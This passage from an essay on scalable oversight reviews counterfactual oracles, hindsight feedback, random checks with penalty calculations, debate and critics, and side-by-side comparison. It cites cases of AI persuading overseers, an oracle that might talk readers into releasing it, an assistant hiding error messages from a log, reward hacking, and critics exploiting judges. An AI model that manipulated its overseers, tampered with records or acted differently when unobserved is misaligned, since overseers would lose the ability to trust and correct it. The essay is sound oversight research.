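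An experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that a test with varied readers can reveal little about such a bias. They told five of the models to adopt a political persona. In three of them, the choice of persona accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the answers' political position. Having a persona accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the models shifted from that position in response to readers. Instructing a model to adopt a persona differs from training it on one overseer's approval, but in both cases the model can have a strong slant that does not show up when we measure how it responds to readers.

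To find this slant, the developer can vary the overseer instead of the reader, by training copies of the same model on the approval of people with different opinions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did something similar with automated judges, training copies of a small model under 20 pairs of marking instructions. One set of instructions in each pair emphasised a value, such as supportiveness, and the other emphasised its opposite. For social harmony, the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". In all 20 pairs, the copy trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than the copy trained to show its opposite, with average rates of 39.9% and 36.9%. The team had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

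This approach needs a separate training run for every overseer, and a difference between the copies doesn't show which overseer is right. If all the overseers hold the same false belief, the copies will agree, and the developer will need some other way to find out what is true.

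## Ways of judging that do not rely on the persuasive material

An answer key or later events can correct a false belief that all the overseers share. When neither is available, an overseer can bring in a second speaker or change how the answers are compared, but the verdict still depends on arguments.

### Scoring an answer that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a question-answering AI, or oracle, that earns nothing when people read its answer. They assumed the worst about it: it can write something that would persuade its readers to release it from confinement, and it will do so if release pays. Their procedure has four steps:

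1. People ask about something measurable, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle answers.
2. With a small probability, a random mechanism hides the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

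The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true figure, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting one's true beliefs. Manipulating readers earns no reward, because I is 0 whenever there are readers. The oracle does best by stating the figure it expects if nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) analyzes the design causally and points out that the state of the actual world has no effect on the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning, so users need not lose any real answers.

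Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies whose profits depended on the oracle's predictions. A company earned a fixed amount if nobody read the prediction, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit if people did. If a company would earn 6 with the prediction unread, an oracle scored on what happens after publication could predict 10.5 and be exactly right, because its prediction would bring that profit about. The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, and the company earns 7.8 once that prediction is published. In the experiment, the error on unread predictions fell to zero, but the error on published ones did not, because the oracle was predicting profits if nobody read its predictions, while its users cared about profits after publication.

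The design works only for questions that someone can settle without reading the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if, after an erasure, doctors test the treatment and the automatic system receives the result. The operators also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

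The reviewing assistant does not need the erasures, because reading an argument cannot change what a passage about open-access journals supports. The developer can compare the chosen option with an answer key and ignore the argument, so the displayed material has no effect on the score. This also gives the assistant no reason to explain anything well, as Wen and colleagues' training on the ground truth showed, so an overseer who wants good explanations needs somebody to read them.

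Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a simpler oracle that must choose from a short list of safe answers, such as yes and no. A one-word answer leaves little room for persuasion, but people do read it, so a prediction that a share price will rise can still cause the rise.

### Judging after the consequences are known

A person who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the guess the foresight value of the advice, and proposes that people rate the advice in hindsight instead, once they know the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people who follow bad advice, so a second model simulates the outcome.

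Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot says that option A has it, so the shopper buys option A and gives the chatbot a high rating. Under the new procedure, a model simulates the outcome of the purchase, and the shopper learns that the television is not 8K before rating the chatbot. The model doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by describing the product favourably. This stops the displayed material from influencing the rater's forecast, while still letting it influence the shopper's choice, as good advice should.

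In the experiments, the chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, but the shopper could not. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so overpaying reduced the score. A larger model played the shoppers during training. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try two versions of a small model, Llama-3-8B, in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 right after deciding, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

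| Training | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differ, and the small difference favours the worse chatbot. This is strong evidence for judging in hindsight when the outcome depends on a plain fact about a product. It is less clear how well a model could simulate the results of medical or political advice. Raters also still remembered the conversation, so a charming manner could have raised their ratings somewhat. Buyers learned only whether their product was suitable, not whether a cheaper one would have done as well.

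If a system is rewarded only after real outcomes arrive, it has a motive to influence whatever the overseer will later take to be the outcome. If the chatbot earns its reward after delivery, it gains by persuading the buyer that nobody can see the difference between 8K and 4K. The software assistant that hid error messages from its log would gain even more, because its user relies on the log to find out what happened. MONA avoids this problem by having the overseer approve each step before its results arrive.

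Simulation removes much of this motive, because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot says about it. But a simulation that leaves out the system's influence also leaves out any harm that influence does. If the assistant has altered a log, someone has to check the real computer to find out. Real outcomes are safest to use when the system cannot influence the record of them. For example, a manufacturer's specification written before the conversation is a better record than the buyer's opinion a month later.

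### Random checks against the ground truth

Often someone can establish the truth, but only for a few outputs. Suppose a persuasive error earns the assistant a reward of 1 if nobody checks it and a penalty of L if somebody does, while an honest answer earns 0 either way. If the overseer checks 5% of outputs at random, a persuasive error earns 0.95 − 0.05L on average, which is negative only if L is greater than 19. The penalty must exceed 99 if the overseer checks 1% of outputs, and 4 if it checks 20%.

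When an overseer checks a random 5% of outputs, the argument can still sway the verdict on the other 95%. But the checks also make the score depend on the truth, strongly enough to outweigh the argument's effect. This works only if the assistant cannot predict which outputs will be checked. If the overseer checks only mathematics, errors about history can still raise the assistant's score.

The figure of 19 also assumes that the check is always right. Suppose it gives the correct verdict with probability a, for right and wrong answers alike, and that an honest answer wrongly condemned costs L too. With c as the check rate, persuasion stops paying only when

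L > (1 − ca) / (c(2a − 1))

For a check rate of 5%, this gives:

| Accuracy of the check | Penalty must exceed | Average cost to an honest answer at that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 0 |
| 77% | 36 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 97 | 1.9 |
| 53% | 325 | 7.6 |
| 50% | No penalty is enough | – |

Unreliable checks need very large penalties, which also fall on honest answers, so an assistant allowed to decline questions would soon decline all of them. If a persuasive error is less likely to be penalized than a plain correct answer, because the checker is persuaded by the same arguments as the reviewer, raising the penalty favors the error even more.

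The middle three accuracies are agreement rates from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which measured how well models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody has an answer key for this task, and some of the research concerns risks from systems that do not exist yet, so the team had to use the judgment of experienced researchers as its ground truth.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals that a model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The team then kept only the 92 comparisons in which one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.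 Estimated agreement on these was 77%. The best model tested, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance.

These labels took a lot of expert time. According to Baig and colleagues, four researchers each spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on each group of five research questions. For all 45 questions, that comes to 90 hours, or about an hour for each comparison the team kept.

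Researchers can also agree and still be wrong, because they may share a preference for a kind of proposal that seldom works. The table may therefore be too optimistic about checks of this sort.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a more objective test for a similar case. A funder could support both the project an AI recommends and another chosen at random, then reward the AI according to how much better its choice turned out. This test takes as long as the research does. By then, the developer may have retrained the AI several times, and the result would apply to a policy that no longer exists.

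Baig and colleagues found one easy improvement. They had told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models' explanations suggested that they often did anyway. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question. Hiding something a judge should ignore may therefore work better than asking the judge to ignore it, though the size of the gain is very uncertain because there were only 18 such pairs.

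### Adding an opponent

If nobody can check an answer, an overseer can at least hear from a system rewarded for finding faults in it. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides who is right. Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for one answer, as the reviewing assistant does. Debate keeps the adviser's argument and adds an opposing one, which is supposed to correct the first argument's influence on the verdict.

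Early support for debate came from Khan and colleagues (2024), whose judges could not see the passage under discussion. Debate between stronger models made these judges more accurate than consultancy did, and selecting debaters for persuasiveness raised accuracy further. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews this work and notes that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which many of the people misled by a single adviser went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. The reviewer with three minutes falls between a judge who cannot see the passage and one who can read it, so an opponent who could point to the right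 paragraph might help a good deal.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate where the judge could see the whole problem. One model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. Debate improved the verdicts in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected almost no additional correct answers.

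In the successful pairings, unlike the failures, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two failures, judges checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and merely reported that the critic disagreed. These differences plausibly explain the results, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough.

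These judges faced debaters that nobody had trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained theirs in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. One model learned to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic of the solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

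Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge got steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge stayed about as reliable as at the start when a critic was added. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the team rewarded correct answers directly, so debate with a critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain at the peak is small, but it matters more that accuracy then stayed near the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

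But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favored longer ones. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by capping critiques at 150 words, which also limits what an honest critic can explain. They think debate training will probably lead to exploiting the judge unless developers restrict the players. In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

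People are the judges that matter most here, and the evidence about them is modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total, on little-known scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between two claims, read an exchange between AI systems, and chose again.

| Judge | Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
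|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People judged more accurately after a debate but not after hearing from a single adviser. Even with debate, their accuracy was only 57.6%, not far above guessing. Pooling several people's verdicts after a debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Results for the AI judges varied by model, and the fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy could be chance. An opposing debater is of little use to a judge who listens only to the side they already believe. When the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false view of a topic, reading a debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%.

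In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some of the human judges explained their verdicts. Those who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to be right more often, although the samples were small. Judges who mentioned that an argument was playing on people's biases were not clearly more or less accurate than those who didn't. Looking for concrete evidence may therefore help judges more than spotting manipulation.

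*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two systems cooperate instead of compete, reducing their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. It fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only a judge who checks. The procedure presumably depends on both systems' willingness to cooperate, which an overseer can't take for granted if persuasion is rewarded more.

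### Putting the answers side by side

Sometimes the overseer can weaken an argument's influence without adding new material. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions and paired each model's answer with a different answer from another model. In one version, a user replied to the model with the rival answer and its full reasoning. In another, the model saw both answers together and had to choose the more accurate one. In a third, the user asserted the rival answer without giving reasons.

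| How the rival answer arrived | Model gave up a right answer | Model gave up a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the model's own | 31% | 56% | 25 points |
| As a user's reply, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 21 points |
| As a user's reply, "The answer should be …" | 76% | 93% | 17 points |

The first two rows used the same reasoning, but the models were more likely to accept it when it was presented as a reply, whether it was right or wrong. The bare assertion was by far the most persuasive, and the models were worst at telling right from wrong when they were given it. So models in conversation are swayed partly by pressure to agree, which a side-by-side comparison removes.

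Side-by-side comparison does not remove the influence of the argument itself. Models still gave up nearly a third of their right answers, and one of the eight, GPT-4o mini, was more easily persuaded side by side than in conversation. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and the experiment did not include human judges. Comparison also introduces its own biases. In the study of research proposals, reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. An overseer can reduce this order effect by asking twice, once in each order.

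### Which of these work better on whole policies

Random checks are most useful to an overseer who is judging a whole policy, because they can base the verdict entirely on the checked answers. A reviewer deciding whether to accept one answer about open-access journals learns little from a check on an answer about something else.

Plan C came with twenty sample arguments that the assistant had chosen. Suppose the reviewer instead draws twenty passages at random, compares the assistant's answers with the answer key without reading the arguments, and commits in advance to approve only if at least 17 are right. An assistant that is right 95% of the time has a 98% chance of passing, while one that is right 60% of the time has less than a 2% chance. The arguments affect neither figure, so the overseer does not need a penalty of 19 to deter persuasion.

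A bad policy can still pass by luck. If the reviewer tested 1,000 policies that are each right 60% of the time, about 16 would pass. A second random sample would probably eliminate all of them, because each is unlikely to pass by luck again.

A developer who scores single outputs could also train only on the checked ones, but would lose the feedback on the rest. Someone deciding about an unchecked answer can use the checks only as evidence of how reliable the policy that produced it is. Where the overseer does rely on penalties, a policy that loses approval can lose the reward for hundreds of later outputs, while a bad mark for one output usually takes away at most the reward available for that output.

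Leaving answers unread and waiting for outcomes are also more useful for judging policies than for judging single answers. An overseer can leave a few answers unread to learn about the others, but this does not help a person who needs to use one of the unread answers. Good advice sometimes ends badly, so a single outcome is weak evidence about a single piece of advice, while a few hundred outcomes provide considerable evidence about the adviser. Both methods require the policy to behave the same way whether or not anybody is checking, and to stay the same until the results arrive.

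Debate and side-by-side comparison gain less, because they help a judge with one case at a time. If the same kind of argument misleads the judge in every case, more cases will not correct the error. A critic could be more useful if it searched the policy for its worst failures, as a paired-reader test does for flattery. It might find a passage that plainly contradicts the assistant's answer, which the reviewer could confirm by reading one paragraph. A single failure would not show how often the assistant fails, so the reviewer would still need the random sample.
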